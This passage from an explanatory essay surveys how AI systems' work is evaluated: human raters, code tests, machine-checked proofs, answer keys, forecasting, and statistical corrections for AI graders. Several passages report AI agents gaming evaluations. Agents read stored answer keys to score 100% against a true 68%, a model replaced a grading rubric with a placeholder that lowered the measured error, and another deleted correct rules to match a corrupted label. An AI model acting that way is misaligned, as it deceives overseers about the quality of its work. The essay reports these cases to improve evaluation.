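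Both reviewers rejected the work, with one paper scoring 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals for detecting a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

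The study also shows that the human experts improved on AI review mainly by being more severe and by knowing which faults mattered. The agents could send their drafts to an AI reviewer, which raised many of the same criticisms as the experts and never recommended acceptance. But it mostly returned a "weak reject" and listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A separate AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

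Readers have obvious reasons to discount the human verdicts. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and argue that the papers were plainly bad. That is believable, since both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

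A less obvious weakness is that both papers were rejects. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they therefore can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or just reject everything. The same is true of the human reviewers, who never had a good AI-written paper to accept.

This method would also be hard to use for tracking progress. Kirgis and colleagues call it repeatable because new unpublished papers can supply new questions, but each new question would bring new authors with their own idea of what deserves a 2 or a 4. If next year's agents scored 4, readers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better agents. TREC avoids this problem by freezing its labels. Kirgis and colleagues can't do that because every paper an agent writes is new.

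### Where human grading runs out

The most obvious limit of human grading is the time and money it takes. A typical TREC track takes six contractors two to four weeks, or 12 to 24 person-weeks, and NIST also has to train and monitor them. Professional work costs much more per item, as GDPval showed, and reviewing the agents' research took days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. A developer who changes a system every week also can't wait a month to find out whether the last change helped.

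A project that can't afford enough raters may gain little by insisting on human ones. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in a specialised field in Brazilian Portuguese, still treats labels from several experts as the gold standard. But it suggests that when there is money for only one rater, AI labels may be a stable basis for ranking search systems. This worked for measures that give more credit to relevant documents near the top of the list, but not for those that only count the relevant documents in the top ten, perhaps because the AI grader was too lenient.

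Long generated answers cause a deeper problem because human labels for them are hard to reuse, and reuse made TREC's labels worth paying for. Many search engines return the same document, so one judgment of it can help evaluate all of them for years. Two AI assistants almost never write the same report, and Dietz and colleagues note that changing a single word can spoil a good answer, so a human judgment of one report is little help in evaluating another.

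People can still write the criteria and keep them fixed when an AI does the grading. The organisers of a 2025 TREC track on reports that help readers judge whether news is trustworthy had rubrics and human grades, but the grades covered only that year's entries. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes their solution, an AI grader that applies the same rubrics to later systems. It is given instructions modelled on those for the human raters, along with some graded examples. Because the AI grader now interprets the rubrics, somebody has to check that it still does so as the raters would.

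The last limit is expertise. Almost any careful adult can judge whether a web page answers an everyday question, but the people best able to judge the agents' research were the few who had spent months on the same problem, and they had a stake in the answer. As AI systems take on more specialised work, a project will find fewer raters who are both qualified and independent, and it may eventually have to choose between the two.

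## The case for checks that need no one's opinion

When qualified, independent raters are hard to find, a project can use checks that don't need a rater. Anyone who runs the same program on the same input should get the same result, whatever they think of the work. People still have to choose each check, but they can do so before the work arrives, and nobody has to reinterpret it years later.

An evaluator can run code against tests, have a computer check a proof, compare an answer with a stored one, or wait and see what happens in the world.

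### Running code against tests

SWE-bench Verified is a well-known test of AI coding that uses real problems from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that the evaluator then runs two sets of tests. One set should fail before the patch and pass after it, while the other should pass both times, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

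The projects' programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes. A pass means that the new code gives the expected results in the cases those programmers thought of, but the code could still fail in others.

METR (2026), a group that measures what AI agents can do, studied how much this leaves out. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, four people who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Because maintainers sometimes reject good work, METR mixed in human-written patches that the projects had already accepted and adjusted for how often the reviewers rejected those. After that adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The share varied by model, and LeadDev, a publication for software managers, puts it between half and two-thirds.

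Some of the refusals were about code quality, which nobody expected the tests to measure. But daily.dev's summary of the study also lists patches that broke unrelated code or didn't do what they were meant to do. Tests should catch those faults, so these tests didn't check enough.

METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do, because the agents, unlike human developers, couldn't revise their work after feedback. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. In a weaker finding that may matter more for tracking progress, the quality that maintainers saw seemed to improve more slowly than the test scores did. If that finding holds up, a check that never changes can still exaggerate progress, because models improve faster at what it covers than at what it leaves out.

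Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but equally good solution may fail. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, which it considered relatively low.

The least demanding test is whether a program crashes. Fuzzing tools feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and record any failures. This takes little human effort because nobody has to work out the right output for each input. But a program can be wrong without crashing, as when a payroll program pays everyone twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes this point about logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

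### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones somebody tests. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, people or AI models write proofs in a formal language, and a small core program checks that every step follows. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this suits AI models well, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

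No person has to read a computer-checked proof to verify it. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the proof is 13 million lines long. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages, and mathematicians took months to verify it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic and a company called Theorem applied the method to ordinary software. They started from existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that for 239 entry points (the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library), the program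 exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. An assertion is a condition in the code that must hold when the program reaches it.

The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have established the same thing. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, according to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026), and the work revealed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Claude patched bugs it found along the way.

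The guarantee covers only the 239 entry points, not the rest of each library. It applies only to single-threaded programs compiled for one type of chip, RISC-V, and running on a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Its definition of correct behaviour comes from the people who wrote the fuzz tests, and is often just that the program shouldn't crash. A library that returns the wrong answer can therefore satisfy the proof, unless somebody wrote an assertion that the wrong answer would violate.

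A valid proof can also prove a statement that nobody intended. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a test of AI models that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave one model the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable, and the checker would correctly accept a proof of it.

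This kind of mistake seems to be common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that translated graduate-level statements into formal versions. Lean accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, AI models wrote formal descriptions of real software systems. The descriptions had almost perfect syntax but scored only about 46% for matching what the code did. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a commercial reason to stress how hard this part is, but the figures come from other people's research.

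Announcements can also obscure the limits of what has been verified. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a joint effort to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. In May 2026, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explained a bug in the system. The verification had established strong properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

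So a person still has to read the statement and decide whether it is the right one. This takes a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. For most software, that person has to be an expert, and nobody knows how to write the statement for "this report is balanced".

### Comparing with a known answer

An output that matches a stored answer agrees with whoever wrote the answer key, and it is correct if the key is correct.

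Deciding what counts as a match can already cause trouble. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that finds problem clauses in contracts. The evaluation compared the words the system quoted (A) with the words a human reviewer had flagged (B), and passed the answer if

(words in both A and B) / (words in either A or B) ≥ 0.5

Suppose the reviewer flagged a clause of 40 different words and the system quoted only the 18 that mattered. The overlap is 18/40 = 0.45, so the answer fails. Wahi found that correct answers failed this way when they left out standard legal wording.

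Wrong answer keys are a bigger problem, because researchers often copy old keys into new tests without checking them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 AI models to look for wrong keys in seven sets of test questions. On a sound question, stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones. If they match it less often, the key may be wrong.

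Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, puts this idea into a formula. The probability that a model matches the key is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The chance of matching the answer key is c for a very weak model and d for a very strong one. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. When d = 0, the formula becomes c × (1 − σ), which falls as ability rises. If the d = 0 curve fits the models' answers better, the method flags the question.

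It flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those analysed. Of these, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those with no single best answer, the key was wrong for 95%.

Those percentages depend on an AI grader, because nobody could recheck some 20,000 questions by hand. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 decide which answer keys were wrong after showing it the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, the method will flag a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may well confirm the flag. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason for a person to check the question, not as a correction.

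The share of suspicious answer keys depends heavily on what the key records. The method flagged 26 of about 6,200 questions in the mathematics tests, where the key is a number. It flagged 32% of the questions in the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, where the key marks which of two replies is better. RM-Bench marks the original reply as better than a version with inserted errors. In the hardest section, the original is short and the version with errors is detailed. The detailed version can still be more useful, so the key records an opinion about how much an error matters.

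JudgeBench, which supplied the correctness labels in the study by Norman and colleagues, falls in between, with 21 of 241 questions flagged. An AI grader tested on it may therefore have some correct judgments marked wrong.

An answer key also has to stay secret. In Wahi's tests, AI agents found stored answers in the files they could reach and scored 100%, although their true success rate was 68%. Wahi now includes a few cases that agents can't pass without cheating, so a perfect score reveals it. Accidental errors in a key can also reveal that a model has seen the answers. Land and Bikel found that one model trained to score other models' answers agreed with 78% of the suspicious keys in the preference tests, while similar models agreed with 38%. It may have seen the keys in training, but Land and Bikel can't confirm this without its training data.

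### Waiting for the outcome

In a forecasting contest, the organisers write a question and the rules for settling it, and the contestants give probabilities. Nobody can leak the answer to them because it doesn't exist yet. The forecasts are then scored against what happens. A good score shows that the forecasts fitted the outcomes, but not that the reasoning was good, and on any single question it may be luck.

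Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where 0 means that they did equally well:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
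| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

This is close to what a long project needs. The questions change every season, but both teams answer the same set, so an easy season helps both. The score doesn't depend on any grader's taste. But the comparison assumes that the professionals are about as good each year.

The main weakness is noise. The summer difference had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots could have been six points worse or better than the professionals. The jump from −20 to about −1 is too large to be noise, but the change from spring to summer is not meaningful. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports a similar result from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on its own set of questions. De Neufville works with an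 AI forecasting company, but the institute made the measurement.

For other kinds of work, people have to measure the outcome, and a measurement is useful only to the extent that it tracks what they want. Suppose the team with the AI research assistant runs a field trial, giving the assistant to a random half of a group of policy analysts. Hours saved are easy to count, but an analyst can save hours by trusting a report that is wrong. Published corrections are closer to what the team wants to know, but they include only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and they may take a year to appear. If the assistant changes every month, the results will by then describe a version nobody uses any more.

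### Programs in place of AI graders

Most work has no tests, proof or known outcome. Two papers from 2026 try to extend mechanical checking to such work. One has an AI model write a grading program, and the other uses mechanical checks to override an AI grader.

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) describes ExecJudges, a method for grading search results. Claude Opus 5.5 receives a search topic and the official guidelines for human raters, then writes a program that answers four questions about any document. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", the program checks whether the document is on the subject, contains some answer, contains the exact answer, and is mainly about the question. A fixed formula turns the answers into a grade from 0 to 3. Single programs tend to grade too high, so Claude writes three, and the method averages their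 grades and rounds down.

Writing the grading programs costs 17 to 49 cents per topic, and running them costs nothing. An AI verdict costs half a cent, so the programs recover their cost after 34 to 98 documents. They give the same grades on every run, and will still do so after Anthropic withdraws the model that wrote them.

Charles Clarke, who with Dietz had argued that AI can't replace human relevance assessors, co-wrote the paper. On the 2019 to 2021 collections from a TREC track, the programs agreed with the human raters about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it read every document. But the researchers had developed and piloted the method on those collections, so its results on other collections are a fairer test. The strongest results there come from a version in which Claude also sees up to 16 human grades for the topic. When the AI graders had the same human grades, this version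 beat or came close to them on all seven collections.

The programs also ranked search systems in nearly the same order as people did, disagreeing on about 3% to 7% of pairs. As with UMBRELA, the overall rate can be low even when disagreement is higher among the best systems.

Running these programs requires no opinion, but they still depend on the AI judgment that went into writing them. One program that Claude wrote for the Salvation Army query lists 1865 and 1878 as key years. Claude chose those years without seeing any human grades for that topic. If it had chosen the wrong years, the program would have looked for the wrong evidence in every document.

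A grading program can contain mistakes, but it is still an improvement on an AI grader. Its standard can't drift, and a person can read the code, find a mistake and fix it, which nobody can do with an AI grader's internal calculations. Writing instructions to the grader into a document won't raise its grade, though somebody could still fill it with the right words. A project that adopts such programs should have a person review them and should test them against human grades before relying on them.

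In Wahi's system, one AI model proposes changes to another's instructions and an AI grader reviews them. Mechanical checks can reject a change that the grader approved, and the grader can't overrule them. The system keeps a change only if the pass rate on a set of test cases doesn't fall. AI review remains useful for questions that no simple rule can settle, such as whether a new instruction is a general lesson or a memorised answer.

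Wahi's experience shows that mechanical checks can go badly wrong too. In an early version, the AI model that was improving a grader's instructions replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader then produced text with no scores in it, and the evaluation software filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. Because human scores averaged close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software selected the placeholder as the best rubric. In another case, software had corrupted a human label, and the model deleted correct legal rules to match it. Wahi's paper is a report from practice with small test sets and no comparison group, so it can't show how much the new system helps. But it suggests that someone should look at a few outputs behind any improved score.

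### Which parts of quality these checks can reach

The team that grades research reports can use a program to confirm that a report's links work, its quotations appear word for word in the cited sources, the figures in its tables add up, and its code produces the published numbers. If the report makes dated predictions, the team can score them later. None of these checks needs a grader, and their results will mean the same thing in the third year as in the first.

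A program can't settle in the same way whether a quotation supports its claim, whether the report left out the best counterargument, or whether it answers the reader's question. An AI-written program could look for signs of these things, but somebody would have to decide which signs count. Even for code, where mechanical checks are most developed, maintainers in the METR study refused half of what passed. Among reports that pass such checks, the share that still aren't good enough could well be higher.

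A failed check is often more informative than a pass. A report whose quotations are all accurate may still be poor, but a single invented quotation makes a report unacceptable, however well it reads. The team can therefore reject any report that fails a mechanical check, as Wahi does, and have raters assess only the rest. It should also publish the failure rate for each check separately. Invented quotations will probably become rare once developers know that a program compares quotations with their sources, and a rise in the overall score may reflect little more than that drop.

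## The case for a small human sample that corrects many AI grades

Reports that pass the mechanical checks contain no invented quotations but may still be poor, and there may be far more of them than the team's raters can read. One compromise is to have an AI grader grade every report while people grade a random sample. The team can compare the two sets of grades on this calibration sample to see how often the AI grader wrongly passes or wrongly fails a report, then use those error rates to correct the pass rate for the remaining reports.

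Human verdicts remain the standard here, so the AI grader can be useful without being good enough to replace people, as long as its verdicts help predict what people would say.

AI grades need correction even when the grader usually agrees with people. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that a grader with 85% agreement can overstate a system's pass rate by as much as 15 percentage points if all its mistakes are wrong passes, or understate it by as much if they are all wrong fails. The errors for two systems could go in opposite directions, so a team that knows only the agreement rate could trust the ranking only if the systems' graded pass rates were more than 30 points apart.

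### Correcting the pass rate

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The formula uses the AI grader's sensitivity (q1), which is the share of good reports it passes, and its specificity (q0), which is the share of bad reports it fails.

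Let t be the true pass rate. The AI grader passes a share q1 of the good reports and, by mistake, a share 1 − q0 of the bad ones. Its expected pass rate is therefore

p = q1 × t + (1 − q0) × (1 − t) = (q0 + q1 − 1) × t + (1 − q0)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In Lee and colleagues' main example, q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.7, so p = 0.6t + 0.3.

| True pass rate | Expected AI-graded pass rate |
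|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

This grader overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones, so it understates improvement. If the assistant's true rate rises from 50% to 90%, the AI-graded rate rises by 24 points instead of 40.

q0 + q1 − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad reports equally often. The formula has no answer when J is 0, because the grades contain no information about quality. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other numbers.

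The team has to estimate q1 and q0 from the calibration sample, which adds uncertainty. With the error rates above and a raw pass rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues find that about 200 human labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. This case is favourable because a raw rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. If the true rate is 50%, their formula implies about 640 labels for an interval 10 points wide, even with unlimited AI grades. Raters who graded a random sample without using the AI grader would need about 380 labels for the same width.

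The AI grades make things worse here because the formula uses the human labels to estimate the grader's error rates but ignores how many of the sampled reports people passed. For a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad reports, Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that the correction can beat human grading alone only if the grader is more than about 85% accurate. At 90% accuracy, it does so only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%.

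Lee and colleagues also checked seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough to beat human-only grading, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels more fully. Let h be the share of the calibration sample that people passed, and a the share of the same sample that the AI grader passed. The estimate is the AI-graded rate on the remaining reports plus the difference between them:

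t = p + (h − a)

Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 reports in a quarter and raters grade 200 of them. The raters pass 180, or 90%. The AI grader passes 162 of those 180 and 6 of the 20 that the raters failed, for a pass rate of 84%. The team therefore adds 6 points to the AI grader's pass rate. If the AI grader passes 85% of the other 9,800 reports, the corrected estimate is 91%. The sensitivity–specificity formula gives 91.7% from the same data.

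This estimate is right on average however bad the AI grader is, provided that the raters' sample is a random draw from the reports the team wants to measure. It can still be noisy. If the AI grader is poor, the difference h − a varies a lot from one sample to the next, and the result can be less precise than h alone. A refinement called PPI++ addresses this by giving the AI grades a weight, λ:

t = h + λ × (p − a)

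Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 gives the raters' own pass rate. The team chooses the weight λ that should give the most precise estimate, so a useless grader gets a weight near zero.

The variance formulas in Lee and colleagues and Dorner and colleagues make it possible to compare the methods. For a grader with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, a random human sample and unlimited AI grades, a margin of 5 points either way takes roughly this many human labels:

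| Method | True pass rate 50% | True pass rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | 384 | 138 |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | 640 | 435 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 292 | 179 |
| PPI++, best λ | 240 | 105 |

PPI++ is the best choice in both columns, but the saving is modest.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to improve on these methods by restricting the AI grader's error rates to a plausible range estimated from the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Treating reports separately according to the AI grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. However, the estimate may no longer be right on average.

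The older sensitivity–specificity formula has one advantage over prediction-powered inference. Its calibration sample doesn't need the same share of good reports as the work being measured. Suppose the team collected its sample when the assistant's true pass rate was 50%. People passed 50% of the sample and the AI grader passed 60%, so prediction-powered inference subtracts 10 points. Two years later, the true rate is 90% and the AI grader passes 84%. Subtracting the old 10 points gives 74%, 16 points too low. The sensitivity–specificity formula gives (0.84 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 90%, as long as the grader's two error rates haven't changed. For the same reason, a team can add extra bad reports to the sample to measure q0 more precisely.

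### The limit on what AI grades can save

The small savings in the table aren't peculiar to that grader. Dorner and colleagues proved that the AI grades can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the AI grader's verdicts and the human ones. They then proved that ρ² is at most one half if the AI grader agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the graded system produces good work. In that case a team that would need 400 human labels without AI still needs at least 200, however many AI grades it buys.

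The example grader shows why. Of 1,000 reports from an assistant with a 90% pass rate, 100 are bad. The grader fails 70 of those but also fails 90 good ones, so it agrees with people on 88% of reports. More than half of its failing verdicts are wrong, because it makes 120 grading mistakes while the assistant writes only 100 bad reports. Here the formula gives a factor of 1.32, well below two.

The theorem assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, the human labels are correct, and raters grade a uniform random sample. It also assumes that the method is right on average and can't use a report's content to predict where the AI grader will go wrong. Some of these assumptions matter little in practice. Dorner and colleagues found much the same limit for prediction-powered inference when the grader gives probabilities, and more careful sampling rarely saved many more human labels for the strongest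 systems.

The most questionable assumption is that the grader agrees with people no more often than the system does good work. This is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, where judging an answer takes about as much knowledge as giving one. But checking can be much easier than doing, especially if the grader has an expert's reference answer. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises from two to four if the AI grader makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades.

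AI graders often missed overstated claims in the study by Chen and colleagues, so it isn't safe to assume that a research report is easier to grade than to write. Over a long project, the savings in human labels will also shrink as the assistant gets better, unless the grader improves along with it. With the example grader, AI grades make each human label worth 1.6 labels when the assistant's pass rate is 50%, 1.32 at 90%, and only 1.08 at 98%.

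Measured savings mostly fit the theory. Dorner and colleagues tested pass-or-fail verdicts on the multiple-choice test MMLU and on MT-Bench, and found a factor above two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the grader gave probabilities on MMLU, the factor also slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the grader. Those models are now old, but the result depends on how much better the grader is than the system it grades, not on how good either is.

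*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a newer test that compared AI graders with ratings from workers, was less encouraging. Adding the AI grades typically made the estimates no more precise than the workers' labels alone, and the intervals were wider at every budget studied. The AI scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings, so they had little information to add. Correction could bring the AI scores to within 0.003 of the workers' average, but a constant that ignored the AI grader did about as well. A corrected average that matches the human one therefore doesn't show that the AI grader contributed anything.

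*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested the sensitivity–specificity correction with eight recent models, each judging the other seven's answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than direct human grading, even under ideal conditions. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as having people grade GPT-5.5 directly. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 judging the small Llama 3.1 8B.

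This is a hard case for AI grading because the tasks were multiple choice and the correction method needs more labels than PPI++, which would probably have done better. Even so, a few dozen labels probably won't turn thousands of AI grades into a precise score.

AI can also help choose which answers humans grade, without grading any itself. Choi and colleagues divided GPT-5.5's answers into groups by the model's stated confidence, then sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample of the same size. Taking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers were in the high-confidence group.

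Savings of a third or a half can still be worthwhile when labels are expensive. On a test like GDPval, even a third would be hundreds of hours of expert time for each model. But a stronger reason to use this method is that it limits the AI grader's influence. A bad grader makes the interval wider or gets a low weight, while a fresh random sample of human grades keeps the estimate centred on what people would say.

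### Failure limits and rare failures

Sometimes a company needs to know only whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test first calculates what share of reports the AI grader should fail if the system's true failure rate is exactly at the limit. If the limit is 10%, the example grader should fail 10% of the good reports and 70% of the bad ones, or 16% of reports overall. The test then subtracts a margin for uncertainty from that share, so that the chance of approving a system that fails too often is no more than about 5%.

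With 10,000 AI grades and 200 human labels, 20 of them for bad reports, the margin is about 3.8 points. The AI-graded failure rate must therefore be below 12.2%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 3.7%. The team would usually refuse an assistant with a true failure rate of 6%, although that rate is well within the limit. If the team knew the grader's error rates exactly, it could approve an assistant with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

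Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap" and found one in every practical method they tried. In this example, the same 200 labels would work better without the AI grader, because the team could then approve the assistant if the human graders failed fewer than about 6.5% of the reports.

Rare failures are harder still. When failures are rare enough, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real failures, as Rohlfs and colleagues point out in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*. This helps explain why only 24 of the 4,002 flags that MagicSchool's original AI graders raised on test cases were correct.

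Suppose 1 in 1,000 research reports contains a dangerous mistake, and the AI grader catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Among 100,000 reports, it flags 90 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones. Only 8% of the flags are correct, and the failure rate based on its grades is about eleven times the true rate.

The correction solves this in theory, but only with a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. If raters check 1,000 harmless reports and find that the AI grader flagged 10, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected failure rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.7%, when the true rate is 0.1%. A random human-graded sample of 1,000 reports would also contain only about one dangerous report, which is too few to estimate what share of dangerous reports the grader catches.

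When failures are this rare, it makes more sense to use the AI grader as a filter and have people read what it flags. MagicSchool designed its system to do this. After the company adjusted the graders, flags on the test cases fell to 88, while correct flags rose to 43. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the team tuned the graders on the same cases it used to measure them, and it checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand.

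Confirmed flags give only a minimum count of failures, because the filter may miss others. MagicSchool's adjusted graders caught every severe failure in its made-up test set, but some graders were tested on very few cases. Catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. Real failures may also be subtler than the made-up ones. If so, a team that uses the detection rate from the test in its correction will underestimate how often its system fails.

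### Reusing one calibration sample

An AI grader may detect one system's mistakes more easily than another's. If a team comparing several systems labels reports from only one, the resulting error rates may therefore not apply to the rest. The sensitivity–specificity formula seems to allow the same rates to be used for every system, because it depends only on how the grader treats good and bad work, but that treatment may differ between systems.

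Suppose system A has a true pass rate of 80% and system B has 85%. For A, the AI grader has the usual q1 of 0.9 and q0 of 0.7. For B, whose style it grades more harshly, q1 is only 0.8. The AI-graded rates are 78% for A and 72.5% for B. If the team corrects both with A's error rates, A comes out at 80% and B at about 71%. B now looks 9 points worse than A, although it is actually 5 points better. The correction makes the error larger because it divides the raw gap of 5.5 points by a J of 0.6.

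*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real example of this. Two AI graders assessed answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the graders' uncorrected results put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting them with a shared calibration sample widened those gaps to 33 and 21.8 points. Both corrected 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong ranking.

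Giving each model its own calibration sample and using PPI++ produced the right ranking but put Gemma's lead at about 14 or 15 points, which was too high. Both graders were very poor at judging Gemma's biology answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18), and no method fully corrected the comparison.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each system, and the difference in J between systems, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to share a calibration sample, but sharing can still mislead when there is no clear difference. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in J included zero for both graders. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one grader and 5.7 with the other, again with intervals that excluded zero.

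Checking J for each system also requires human labels for each system, which removes much of the saving from sharing. In a project that lasts several years, each new version of the assistant is in effect a new system. Its mistakes may be harder to spot than the old version's, so the team should have people grade a fresh sample of its reports. A new AI grader is less of a problem, because the team can run it on reports that people have already graded.

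### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Choi and colleagues work out what happens when they aren't. If people pass a share s of the good reports and a share w of the bad ones, their pass rate is

r = s × t + w × (1 − t)

Suppose raters wrongly fail 5% of good reports and wrongly pass 10% of bad ones. If the true pass rate is 90%, they will pass 0.95 × 90% + 0.10 × 10%, or 86.5%. A perfect correction of the AI grades would also give 86.5%, because it can recover only the grades the raters would have given. More labels would narrow the interval around 86.5%, which would still be the wrong number. The AI grader's estimated error rates measure its disagreement with the raters, so when it correctly passes a report they wrongly failed, that counts as an error.

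This problem doesn't arise when a report's intended users judge whether it is useful to them, but raters can be wrong on questions of fact.

A team can correct for human errors too, by having a panel of experts settle the right verdict on some reports and using those to estimate s and w. But to recover the AI grader's true error rates from imperfect human labels, Choi and colleagues also have to assume that human and AI errors are independent among reports of the same true quality. This means the AI grader is no more likely to misgrade the reports people get wrong than the ones they get right. If people and the AI grader share a weakness, such as overrating confident writing, the assumption fails and the AI grader looks more accurate than it is.

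The same assumption is even more important for methods without human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates the error rates of several AI labelers by comparing their labels with one another. Its method allows for some tasks being harder than others, but otherwise assumes that the labelers' errors are independent. The paper recommends methods that use human labels when they are available and independence is hard to believe.

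## Do AI graders miss what the graded systems miss?

Independent errors also matter when people rely on an AI grader's approval. If the grader and the system it grades have learned the same falsehoods, the grader will pass answers that repeat them.

### How shared errors raise a score

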